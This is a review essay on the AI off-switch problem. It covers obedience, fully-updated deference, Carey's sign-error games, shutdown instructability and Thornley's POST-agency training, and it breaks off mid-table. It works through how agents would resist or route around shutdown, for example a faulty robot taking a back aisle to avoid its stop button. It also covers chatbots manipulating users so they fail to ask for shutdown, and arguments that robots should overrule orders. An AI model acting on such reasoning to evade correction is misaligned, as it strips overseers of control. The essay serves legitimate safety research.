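A robot that makes only one decision has no time to learn. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that gets an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which in a warehouse might be speed, noise and breakages. The human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

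They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always gives the best order. If she does, every set of weights that fits her past orders also ranks her latest order first, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If she sometimes makes mistakes, her orders together are better evidence of what she wants than any single order, and the robot can use them to correct her mistakes. The robot must sometimes disobey her to serve her better than a blindly obedient robot would.

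In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, and eventually followed only the orders that were in fact best. An error-prone human gained more from the robot's selective obedience in the long run but had to wait longer, because the robot learned more slowly from her orders.

Milli and colleagues want a self-driving car to give up control when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. But the theorem assumes that the car's model of people is right, and they think a real robot's model will almost certainly be wrong. For now, they advise designers to make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

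How the robot estimates the weights can help with this. The best robot in theory starts from a prior (its beliefs before any order) and averages over all the weights it still considers possible. A simpler robot ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the past orders most likely. With a suitable limit on the size of the weights, the simpler robot follows the first order if any possible weights would make the ordered action best, and no other robot of this type is more likely to obey that order. Unlike the best robot in theory, it also acts the same if its designers misjudge how error-prone the human is.

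### Learning from choices people were forced to make

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, make the learning part of the off-switch game. They object that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* models an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, which hardly anybody does. Their human has *bounded rationality*, meaning that she tries to choose well but can't always tell similar options apart. She sends the robot a list of her past choices, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she would value a new option. It then acts, defers or does nothing.

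Their longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), sets out the four cases:

| Human | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her errors and the robot's doubt |

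The "certain" column also applies to a robot that is sure of a wrong estimate. Many machine-learning models output a single best estimate with no margin of error, so a robot that relies on one has no measure of doubt that could lead it to defer. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. They also tried three methods that track uncertainty, two of them approximate, and all three led to similar decisions. The reward model that OpenAI trained for GPT-2 gave each text a single score, so a robot that used such a score as its estimate of U would be in the "certain" column.

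Asking can also take up a little of the human's time. If it always does, a robot that is certain of her utility will bypass her even if she is rational, because it expects to learn nothing from her. A robot that is nearly certain can do the same. At 99% certainty, the warehouse robot gains only 0.1 by asking a supervisor who never errs, so it will act alone if interrupting her reduces her utility by 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in charge should not penalise a robot for asking.

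They also argue that people can look irrational because of how researchers question them. Suppose the supervisor cares about speed and quiet. Plan A scores 10 for speed and 2 for quiet, and plan B scores 4 and 8. Neither plan is better on both counts, and she might say that she can't compare them. If somebody makes her choose, she has to weigh speed against quiet on the spot. With weight w on speed, plan A comes out ahead by

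6w − 6(1 − w) = 12w − 6,

so she picks A when w is above 0.5 and B when it is below. If w varies a little around 0.52 from day to day, she will sometimes pick A and sometimes B. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that A is slightly better and that she keeps making mistakes. If it also keeps no margin of error, it will never defer to her.

Developers usually collect preference data for language models by forcing a choice in this way, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Benavoli and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in current alignment methods and would let people answer that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several utilities at once, and they prove that deferring to a rational human is never *dominated*, meaning that no other option beats it. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. When the utilities conflict, acting alone may not be dominated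 either, and something else has to settle the choice. (The title's "non-Archimedean utilities" are a separate proposal, which ranks an order to shut down above every task.)

### Asking is not the same as learning

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI might not defer to people even if it is unsure what they want, and gives two separate reasons.

The first is that the AI may not value information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes an agent worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Designers who want cautious machines might choose such a theory.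 Exact updating takes too much computation for most realistic problems, so a sensible agent would allow for the possibility of updating incorrectly. Neth shows that even a small possibility of this can, in some situations, make it rational to refuse information.

His other reason uses only standard decision theory. An AI called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. She has a 90% chance of liking the hotel, and if she does, the booking is worth 45 on average. If her answer is always right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

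Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, because the line is bad or because she isn't honest with herself. If she wrongly says yes, the booking costs her 5 on average. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were even more confident about the hotel, a smaller error rate would have the same effect. Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of wrong answers, but an assistant that believes everything people say about their wishes would be bad at many jobs.

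In this example, Rob would still never be worse off for hearing Alice's answer before deciding. But at ε = 2% he would book the hotel whatever she answered. Deferring means giving up the option to overrule her, and the theorem about free information doesn't cover that. This matters for shutdown because a robot could listen carefully to an order to stop and then carry on without contradicting the theorem.

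Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer if Rob's prior is reasonable, since Alice's "no" is fairly likely to be a slip. But the point of the off-switch game was to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. If Rob's willingness to stop depends on his prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The action may also be worse than a hotel booking. Neth uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI's plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI is fairly sure that people would approve and doesn't quite trust their answers, it may go ahead without asking.

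People's unreliable answers seem to be the more serious of these two reasons, because designers can't avoid them the way they can avoid an exotic decision theory.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

The proof that deferring is never the worse choice assumes that the human's answer matches the true value of U. This assumption can be false even if she reasons perfectly, because she may lack a fact that the robot has.

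Suppose a pipe has started to leak above the shelf, and only the robot has noticed. The supervisor arranged that shelf her own way, so as far as she knows, restacking it is worth −10, and she would press the button. Because of the leak, restacking is worth +10. The robot expects 10 from acting and 0 from deferring, so it doesn't defer, even though she has reasoned correctly and the robot is acting only for her benefit.

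In the game, the robot can announce its action but can't give its reasons. If it could report the leak and she could go and look, she would approve and the conflict would disappear. But a robot with a faulty camera would also report a leak, and one with a bad goal might do so as an excuse. If she can't check, she has to decide how far to trust the robot, which is often what she was unsure about when she reached for the button. The problem probably gets worse as systems gain more information that their operators can't verify.

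### After the robot has learned all it can

The best-known objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as an attempt to convince CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, that value learning won't work as a safety plan.

A robot that defers because it is unsure will stop deferring once it is sure. When the warehouse robot is 60% sure, it gains 4 by asking a supervisor who never errs. If it watches her for a month and becomes 99% sure, it gains only 0.1 by asking. If she errs 2% of the time, it loses 0.1 by asking. A robot that has learned all it can from people has *fully updated*. It may still have doubts, but nothing people could tell it would change its mind, so it acts on its average estimate like a robot with a fixed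 goal.

The objection also applies before the robot has finished learning. Suppose the supervisor errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the robot could block the button, study her until it knew whether she wanted the shelf restacked, and then decide for itself, it would expect 6. In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those and then choose.

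Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the robot believe that it has nothing more to learn from people. The robot would then also learn nothing from a person pressing the off switch, so it would lose its reason to respect the press. Designers also can't count on correcting a bad prior later. A robot that expects to do well under its present prior has the same reason to resist a new one as an ordinary maximiser has to resist a new goal.

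Some defenders of value learning reply that a robot that has correctly learned what people want *should* overrule their mistakes. Milli and colleagues hold this view about the long term. On this view, full updating is harmful only if the robot ends up with the wrong answer, and the fault then lies in its prior or its model of people, not in the use of uncertainty. Defenders also argue that a robot with a fixed goal is worse, because it has no reason to defer even at the start. A robot that starts out unsure will at least accept correction while it learns, and people can use that time to find faults in it.

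The last answer is the most persuasive for systems that are still learning, though it doesn't help with a robot that can predict what it will later conclude.

The answer about correct learning is true but doesn't help much with shutdown, because people want an off switch for cases where the learning has gone wrong. In those cases, a fully updated robot is as confident as one that learned everything correctly.

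### What the robot has to be unsure about

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the dispute with an AI that its makers believe they have programmed to optimise human preferences. Its actual goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure what that colour is, it has good reason to listen to people about the colour. But it is certain that it should make paperclips, and nothing people do will change that.

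The same can happen less dramatically in the model that Milli and colleagues studied. Their robot ignores an order unless the ordered action would be best under at least one of the weights it considers possible. Suppose the warehouse robot thinks that people care only about the number of parcels at the dock, but is unsure whether they want more or fewer. It can carry ten parcels to the dock, carry ten away, or stand still. Carrying ten to the dock is best if people want more there, and carrying ten away is best if they want fewer. Standing still is never best, so the robot ignores an order to stand still. The supervisor gave the order because somebody was in the aisle, but the robot's model has no feature for people.

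Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that blindly followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and eventually learned the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and propose a check by which a robot can detect that its model is missing some.

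The speeding robot shows the limits of this advice. Its designers wrote a rule about parcels and forgot the staff. If they had built it to learn from people but still described the world to it only in terms of parcels, it would have treated every press as the supervisor's mistake. If they had included a feature for its distance from the nearest person, without knowing how much that mattered, a few presses would have taught it to slow down. So the off-switch game deals with a value mismatch when the designers knew that something might matter but not how much. When nobody thought of it, the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake, and a press gives it no reason to stop.

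A system that learned the wrong goal in training is even harder to fit into the game, because the proofs assume that the robot pursues the human's utility, and the canteen robot, for example, pursues red doors. Its designers could reward it in training for asking before it acts, but it might learn to ask only about the things they had asked about in training. The proofs also don't cover the case that Carey raised, an error in the code that interprets the press of the off switch.

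## The sign-error game: an AI whose reward code is wrong

Carey built a series of small games around a coding error. The games use a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share one goal that only the person knows. The robot learns what the person wants from her orders, much as in the off-switch game, but one robot in ten has a reversed sign in the code that defines its reward. The robot does not account for the possibility that its code could be wrong.

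### How the faulty robot reads an order

Carey's games are abstract, but the warehouse can illustrate them. The robot can sweep the floor, which is worth 1 to the supervisor, or restack her shelf, which is worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 1 if she has her own system for that shelf and 0 if she doesn't, so restacking is worth −50 or 2, with equal probability. Only she knows θ. She orders one of the two jobs, and the robot then decides for itself which one to do, assuming that she orders the better job at least 99% of the time.

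With the correct code, the robot does what the supervisor says. An order to sweep is strong evidence that θ is 1, so the robot sweeps, and an order to restack is strong evidence that θ is 0, so it restacks. If every robot worked like this, the supervisor would gain 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average.

The faulty code has 2 + 52θ instead. Restacking now seems to be worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than sweeping. By this formula a sensible person would always order restacking, so the robot treats an order to sweep as a mistake. Because that mistake is equally likely whatever θ is, the robot learns nothing about θ from the order. It still considers both values of θ equally likely, calculates the expected value of restacking as (2 + 54)/2 = 28, and goes to restack the shelf.

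In half of these cases she does have a system, and the robot's mistake loses her 50. This happens in 5% of all games. She would be better off with no robot, because even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other game, her expected payoff would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Her actual expected payoff is −1.05, because a working robot that sweeps gains her 1, not 2.

She now has a stop button that works in the aisle in front of the shelf, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot treats the button as one more order to weigh, it compares 28 with 0, concludes that she pressed it by mistake, and still restacks the shelf.

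### Why the off-switch theorem does not help

The faulty robot is very uncertain about what the supervisor wants, and that uncertainty was supposed to make it defer to her. In the off-switch game, the gain from deferring to a rational person was E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0). With the true values of 2 and −50, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1, so a robot at the shelf should wait for her decision. With the faulty values of 2 and 54, the robot is certain that restacking is good and unsure only how good, so the gain is 28 − 28 = 0, and any chance that she makes a mistake makes it negative.

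The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs match the true odds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated this assumption and left wrong models to future work. Under the same assumption, Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. Benavoli and colleagues let both players know the robot's prior, but concede that this is unlikely in practice. Carey's faulty robot permanently violates the assumption, because no number of orders will bring its beliefs closer to the truth.

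How much this counts against value learning depends on a detail of the game, which is that θ can't be negative. Suppose the robot had thought θ = −1 possible. The faulty formula would then give 2 + 52 × (−1) = −50, which is the right answer. An order to stop would point to θ = −1, and the robot would stop, with the typo still in its code. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the weights could be positive or negative, so a robot with every sign reversed would simply have learned reversed weights and behaved well. (This works only if the code uses the same formula for learning and for acting. If the sign is wrong only where the robot chooses its actions, it learns correctly what she wants and then does the opposite.)

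So a value learner can work correctly despite some coding errors, if one of the possibilities it considers happens to cancel the mistake. Carey replies that for full protection, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can reason over all possible worlds and values, so designers will use shortcuts, and each shortcut can have a bug or leave out something important. That seems right for any system complex enough to need a value learner.

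Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause similar trouble, but a wrong prior may be easier to overcome. Suppose the formula is correct, but a typo sets the robot's prior for θ = 1 to one in ten million. If the supervisor slips 1% of the time, her order to sweep raises the odds of θ = 1 about 200-fold, and her order to stop at the shelf raises them about 300-fold. The robot now assigns a 0.6% chance to her having a system, expects about 1.7 from restacking, and carries on. A third order would convince it, but nothing she says will convince the robot with the reversed sign, or one whose prior for θ = 1 is exactly zero.

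Value learners can also fail in milder ways. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes the rules of the off-switch game but leaves the robot's model correct. In one version, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot can propose either of two actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might still be good, so it sits out the round and then proposes the other one. Letting the person also answer "wait" fixes this, because they can then reject a proposal without ordering a shutdown. The post argues that robots like this mostly pause or ask again, so they may be safe enough even though they are not strictly corrigible.

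Carey's faulty robot does exactly what it was told not to do. A comment under the post helps explain the difference. Its writer thinks that people's mistakes do little harm as long as the robot knows how people err, and that serious problems arise when the robot's model of people or its prior is wrong.

### The hard override and the back aisle

Carey next considers a *hard override*, a stop that takes effect whatever the agent would choose. Suppose the supervisor tells every robot to sweep, then presses the button on any robot that comes to her shelf. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, so the game is now worth 0.9. She can raise the value to 1.45 by using what she knows about θ and letting the robots restack when she has no system. If none of the robots were faulty, the value would be 1.5.

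She can tell that something is wrong when she sees a robot at her shelf after she told it to sweep, even if she doesn't know what the error in the code is.

The faulty robot walks into range of the button because, by its own formula, she has no reason to press it. Carey's next game adds a way to avoid the button, which in the warehouse could be a back aisle that its signal doesn't reach. The robot puts the chance that she will stop it by mistake in the front aisle at less than 1 in 400. That gives the front aisle a small expected loss, less than 1/400 × 28 = 0.07, while the back aisle has none. So the robot takes the back aisle, where the override can't work.

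This robot isn't very perceptive, and in that respect the game probably understates the problem. If the robot learned from experience that she stops half of the robots that reach her shelf, it would expect to lose 14 in the front aisle and would go to much more trouble to avoid the button.

Designers might try rewarding the robot for shutting down. Carey tries a reward of 100, and every robot, working or faulty, then goes to the front aisle and switches itself off, so the supervisor gains nothing. No other fixed reward would do better here, because it would have to be at least 28 to make up for what the faulty robot expects to lose. A working robot never expects more than 2 from its job, so it would shut down too.

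Utility indifference avoids this by paying each robot what it would have expected if it had carried on. Carey uses a simple version, which calculates the payment once the robot has reached the front aisle. The faulty robot then loses nothing if she stops it, so its choice between the aisles depends on whatever else differs between them. If the back aisle costs it 0.01, it comes to the front and she can stop it. If the back aisle earns it 0.01, it goes round. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small cost, because the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. (Holtman's car-factory agent later disabled its button for a gain of about this kind.)

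The table gives the result of each game. The last column lists the formal demands from Soares and colleagues that, according to Carey, the robot breaks.

| Game | What the faulty robot does | Value to the supervisor | Demand broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | Restacks the shelf | −1.05 | |
| Button it may ignore | Restacks the shelf | −1.05 | Stop when told |
| Hard override | Stops when told | 0.9 to 1.45 | |
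| Override with a back aisle | Goes round | −1.05 | Don't prevent the press |
| The same, with 100 for stopping | Switches itself off, as do working robots | 0 | Don't press your own button |
| The same, with indifference; back aisle costs 0.01 | Stops when told | At least 0.9 | |
| The same, with indifference; back aisle earns 0.01 | Goes round | −1.05 | Don't prevent the press |

The fourth demand is that the robot should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders. The robot fails this demand too in the games with a back aisle, because going round the button could equally stand for building a helper that has no button.

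Designers could extend the payment to cover the choice of aisle, but the robot would then be exactly indifferent between the aisles, and its design would not determine which one it takes. If they made it defer to the supervisor whenever it was indifferent, it would defer wherever it could shut down, because the payment always makes stopping as good as its best alternative. There would then be little point in making the robot autonomous. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

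### A check that a mislabelled order can pass

A robot might be able to notice for itself that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues proposed a test for this, in which the robot begins with a trial period:

1. For a fixed number of orders, it does exactly what the person says.
2. After each order, it looks for the weights that best explain that single order, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights.
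3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

With a good model, almost any single order is the best one under some set of weights, so the answer should nearly always be yes. Milli and colleagues simulated a trial of ten orders. Robots whose models left out features did better with the test than without it, and robots with complete models did no worse in the long run.

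The robot that thinks people care only about the number of parcels at the dock would fail this test, as it should. If three of its ten trial orders were orders to stand still, it could explain only the other seven, and it would go back to obeying. The test should also catch the reversed sign if Carey's game ran many times with the same supervisor. When θ is 1, she orders sweeping every time, and none of those orders fits the faulty formula.

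But the robot runs this test with its own software, and Carey shows how the test can miss a different bug. Suppose the robot's code gives "stop" and "slow down" the same label, "brake", and the robot slows down whenever it decides for itself to brake. During the trial, the supervisor orders it to stop each time somebody steps into the aisle. The robot obeys, records ten orders to brake, and passes the test because its model predicted all ten. From then on it acts on its own estimates, so when somebody steps into the aisle and the supervisor orders a stop, it slows down but keeps moving toward them.

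The test compares the robot's predictions with its own record of the orders, so it can't reveal a mistake in how the robot makes the record. The problem would be obvious to anyone who watched the robot and knew what the supervisor had ordered, but only after the trial, because the robot does stop during the trial.

### A small module that people can verify

Carey would therefore leave the stop to a small verified module that watches for the order to shut down, and asks three things of the system around it:

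- the module can override whatever the system is doing;
- the system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has some small incentive to keep the module.

All of this should hold even if programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere.

The override works only if the supervisor's order reaches the module, the module recognises it, and the halt reaches every motor. The module also needs its own definition of stopping, because passing the order through the robot's list of actions would bring back the mix-up between "stop" and "slow down". It needs its own input too. If it gets its orders from the speech recogniser that also feeds the learning code, it will miss them whenever the recogniser fails to pick them up.

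Verification can prove that the module's code meets its written specification, but not that the specification is what people need. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that shutdown is easy to define for simple systems, where somebody can pull the plug, and much harder for advanced ones. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. They would like a shutdown to end the system's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. It's hard to see how a very small module could do all that. It could probably guarantee a crude stop, but people would have to decide in advance whether that is safe.

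The demand about incentives is harder to meet. The module can be independent of the reward code, but the robot's reason to leave the module alone comes from that code, which may be wrong. In the game with the back aisle, the override works perfectly, but the faulty reward leads the robot to bypass it.

A small incentive to keep the module would help in some of the games. Where the back aisle earns the robot 0.01, a bonus of 0.02 for staying in range of the button would bring it to the front. But the bonus would have to be much larger for a robot with no compensation that had learned to expect to be stopped and lose 14. The bonus is also another line of reward code, and if a programmer reverses its sign, the robot will give up other reward to get rid of its button.

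Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system with all three properties within CIRL, but does not describe one. Six years later, Carey and Everitt reported that no algorithm yet gave a system a reason to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

If the robot can't affect the module and has no back aisle, the first of the three properties is enough, as was the case with GPT-2 and its reversed sign.

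### Why somebody has to notice first

The override in Carey's game is only as good as the person who uses it. Suppose the supervisor catches a faulty robot at her shelf with probability n, and otherwise follows the best policy. The game is then worth

1.45 − 2.5(1 − n).

If she never looks, this is −1.05, the same as with no button. She has to catch at least 42% of the dangerous cases for the robots to be worth having. If a mistake lost her 5,000 instead of 50, she would have to catch more than 99.4% of them.

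Carey and Everitt set out what must be true of the system and the person together for a shutdown order to keep people safe. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that a user doesn't end it, or open a new window after she has. Their definition, which they call *shutdown instructability*, has three parts:

- *Obedience.* If the person asks for a shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
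- *Vigilance.* The person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would be better off on average without the system. The system must make sure that she does.
- *Caution.* At any rate on average, a shutdown leaves her no worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

Without the last condition, a chatbot could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, and then even an alert user would have no reason to ask it to stop.

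The three conditions guarantee that the person does not lose on average. Whenever running on would be worse for her than stopping, vigilance means she asks for a stop and obedience means she gets it. In all other cases, running on is at least as good for her as stopping. So overall she does at least as well as if the system always stopped, and caution means that always stopping is worth at least 0 to her.

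Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*, which roughly means that the person would still do at least as well with the system as with a shutdown if her values changed, as long as the change didn't make her less vigilant. This matters when the reward is wrong because these conditions protect the person whatever she turns out to value. A system that merely knows when to stop doesn't give her this protection. They describe a chatbot that first manipulates the user into making misleading requests, then works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down in all the right cases, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, she would score −1 with it and 0 without it.

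A test of utility indifference shows that obedience alone is not enough. Half of the users in the test would prefer a shutdown, and the system gains a little by manipulating them. It never disobeys, but some of the manipulated users fail to ask for the shutdown they need. The average user ends up at −1/4, worse off than if she had switched the system off. Causal indifference, a variant Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fails in the same way, although it is better at preparing for an order to stop and at avoiding helpers that would ignore one. Both designs remove a motive to resist shutdown, but neither gives the system a reason to keep the user well informed.

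A value learner can also undermine vigilance if its prior is wrong. Carey and Everitt imagine one that manipulates a user because it believes it knows how this distorts her answers and can correct for it. If it is right about which of two types of user she is, she gains more than 2/3 on average, but if she is the other type, she gets −2/3. A system that does not manipulate her and follows her instructions gives her 2/3 whichever type she is.

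Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions. It is sound in theory, but vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person, so the algorithm needs her true utility function. They admit that anyone who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for a way to stop the system. A coding error in the utility function would also do more harm than one in the task reward. If its sign were reversed inside the vigilance condition, the system would make sure that she asked for a shutdown when things were going well, and would be free to mislead her when they weren't. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training a system to explain the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, and favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible. It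 is still unknown whether any of these comes close enough to guaranteeing vigilance.

Vigilance is demanding in another way. Carey and Everitt base the person's expected outcome on how the system actually behaves, given what she can observe, rather than on her beliefs about it. A supervisor who sees nothing wrong with a robot that will do harm on average fails the condition, however carefully she watched.

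Even a vigilant supervisor may not be able to single out the faulty robots. Suppose that a working robot is worth 1 point, a faulty one does 50 points of damage, and they look alike until the damage is done. If one in ten is faulty, the average value per robot is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so a vigilant supervisor stops them all and loses the nine good ones in every ten. If one in a hundred is faulty, the average is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. She can then leave them all running and still count as vigilant, and every faulty robot will do its damage even though its stop button works.

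## Agents built to accept shutdown whatever their goal

The faulty robot in Carey's games ignored its supervisor because the same faulty reward code defined both its task and its reason to obey her. Several designs try to separate the two, so that an agent lets people switch it off whatever its goal. Thornley proved three theorems that explain why this is difficult, and they helped him choose which ordinary feature of preferences to give up in his own design.

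### Why most preferences lead to tampering

In the first theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
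2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between things it is indifferent between.
5. Its preferences are consistent, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

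Soares and colleagues had proved a similar result for agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's assumptions cover a wider class of agents and are harder to avoid. For example, an agent that violated the second assumption would be useless. Utility indifference violates the first, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

An agent with no preference about the button would also escape the problem. The second theorem limits how often this can happen if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent looks for facts and prefers more to fewer. It can find between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or in a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one. Then it must prefer that short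 run to a long run with 1 fact, and prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. For each short run, there is at most one long run to which the agent is indifferent, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The agent might still leave the button alone if tampering took too much time. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. If the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Designers could make the agent less patient, but then it would be less useful.

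Training the agent to dislike tampering looks like the easiest way to break one of the assumptions, the third, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked. The agent might learn something narrower than intended, as the CoinRun agent did, and avoid blocking the button but still build a decoy or talk the supervisor out of pressing it. A general aversion to tampering might also be too weak to stop the agent once it finds an unusually large gain.

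### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad objects that the agent in the first theorem has not been asked to do anything. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop should likewise make an agent think that carrying on is more dangerous, because people who ask it to stop probably have a reason. The request also changes the agent's options, which are now to stop when asked or to carry on despite being asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to stop, even if it would rather have kept running had nobody asked.

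The point about beliefs does not contradict the theorem. If the request convinces the agent that it is better off stopped, the theorem predicts that it will cooperate. The point about wishes means that the theorem does not apply to some agents, because an agent that dislikes defying a request violates the third assumption.

Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what agents will prefer once somebody has asked them to stop. Thornley expects that building agents that always do what people want will remain difficult, because human preferences are complex and engineers can't see what training has produced. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

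Thorstad is probably right about an agent that works as intended, but Carey's robot interpreted the order to stop as a mistake, so it learned nothing about the danger from the order.

### Preferences that ignore when the run ends

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), gives up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The warehouse robot would prefer a full shift with 400 parcels to one with 300, and a half shift with 200 to one with 100, but it would have no preference between any full shift and any half shift.

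Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between 200 parcels in a half shift and 400 in a full one, adding one parcel to the full shift would make it prefer that shift. If it lacks a preference between them, the extra parcel changes nothing. Thornley defines these terms by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

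In the real world an agent rarely picks the length of its run outright. It can only make some lengths more likely, as the robot did when it parked a pallet in front of the stop button. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind compares two such options X and Y by adding up their value for each possible length l. It chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l).

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. An ordinary maximiser would first multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent omits the probabilities, so it behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down.

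An ordinary robot parked the pallet in front of the button because that raised its expected score from 300 to 370, although the detour took 10 points off both a half shift (200) and a full one (400). The new robot compares 200 + 400 = 600 with 190 + 390 = 580 and doesn't block the button. The design can tolerate a wrong goal because the robot counts the points lost at each shift length but not the gain from a longer run, so it would make the same choice even if a full shift were worth a million points.

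The same calculation shows two limits. If blocking the button didn't lower the score, both options would score 600 and the robot might do either. If blocking it had a small side benefit, the robot would block it. Carey's robot with utility indifference had this weakness too.

The rule also applies only when both options leave the same lengths possible. In a simple game where the agent can choose the length with certainty, an agent with these preferences picks at random, so it delays its own shutdown about half the time.

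### A reward for tossing a coin

To train such an agent, designers need a reward that makes it vary the length of its runs but still pursue its goal effectively within each run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins until it shuts down, and each board has a button that delays shutdown by a few steps.

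The agent plays the same board many times in a row. In the i-th game, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- a is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length;
- k is the number of lengths available;
- m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

Suppose a short run lets the agent reach a coin worth 2, and a long run a coin worth 4. Dividing by m makes each worth 1, so the long run has no advantage. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in each of the first four games, a fifth long run multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent can't see what it chose before, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as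 possible in each.

They score the two parts separately. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, on average, given the length it chose.

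The first agents never faced an unfamiliar board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 boards of up to five squares by five and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training board. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared the new reward with an ordinary one equal to the value of each coin collected.

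| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
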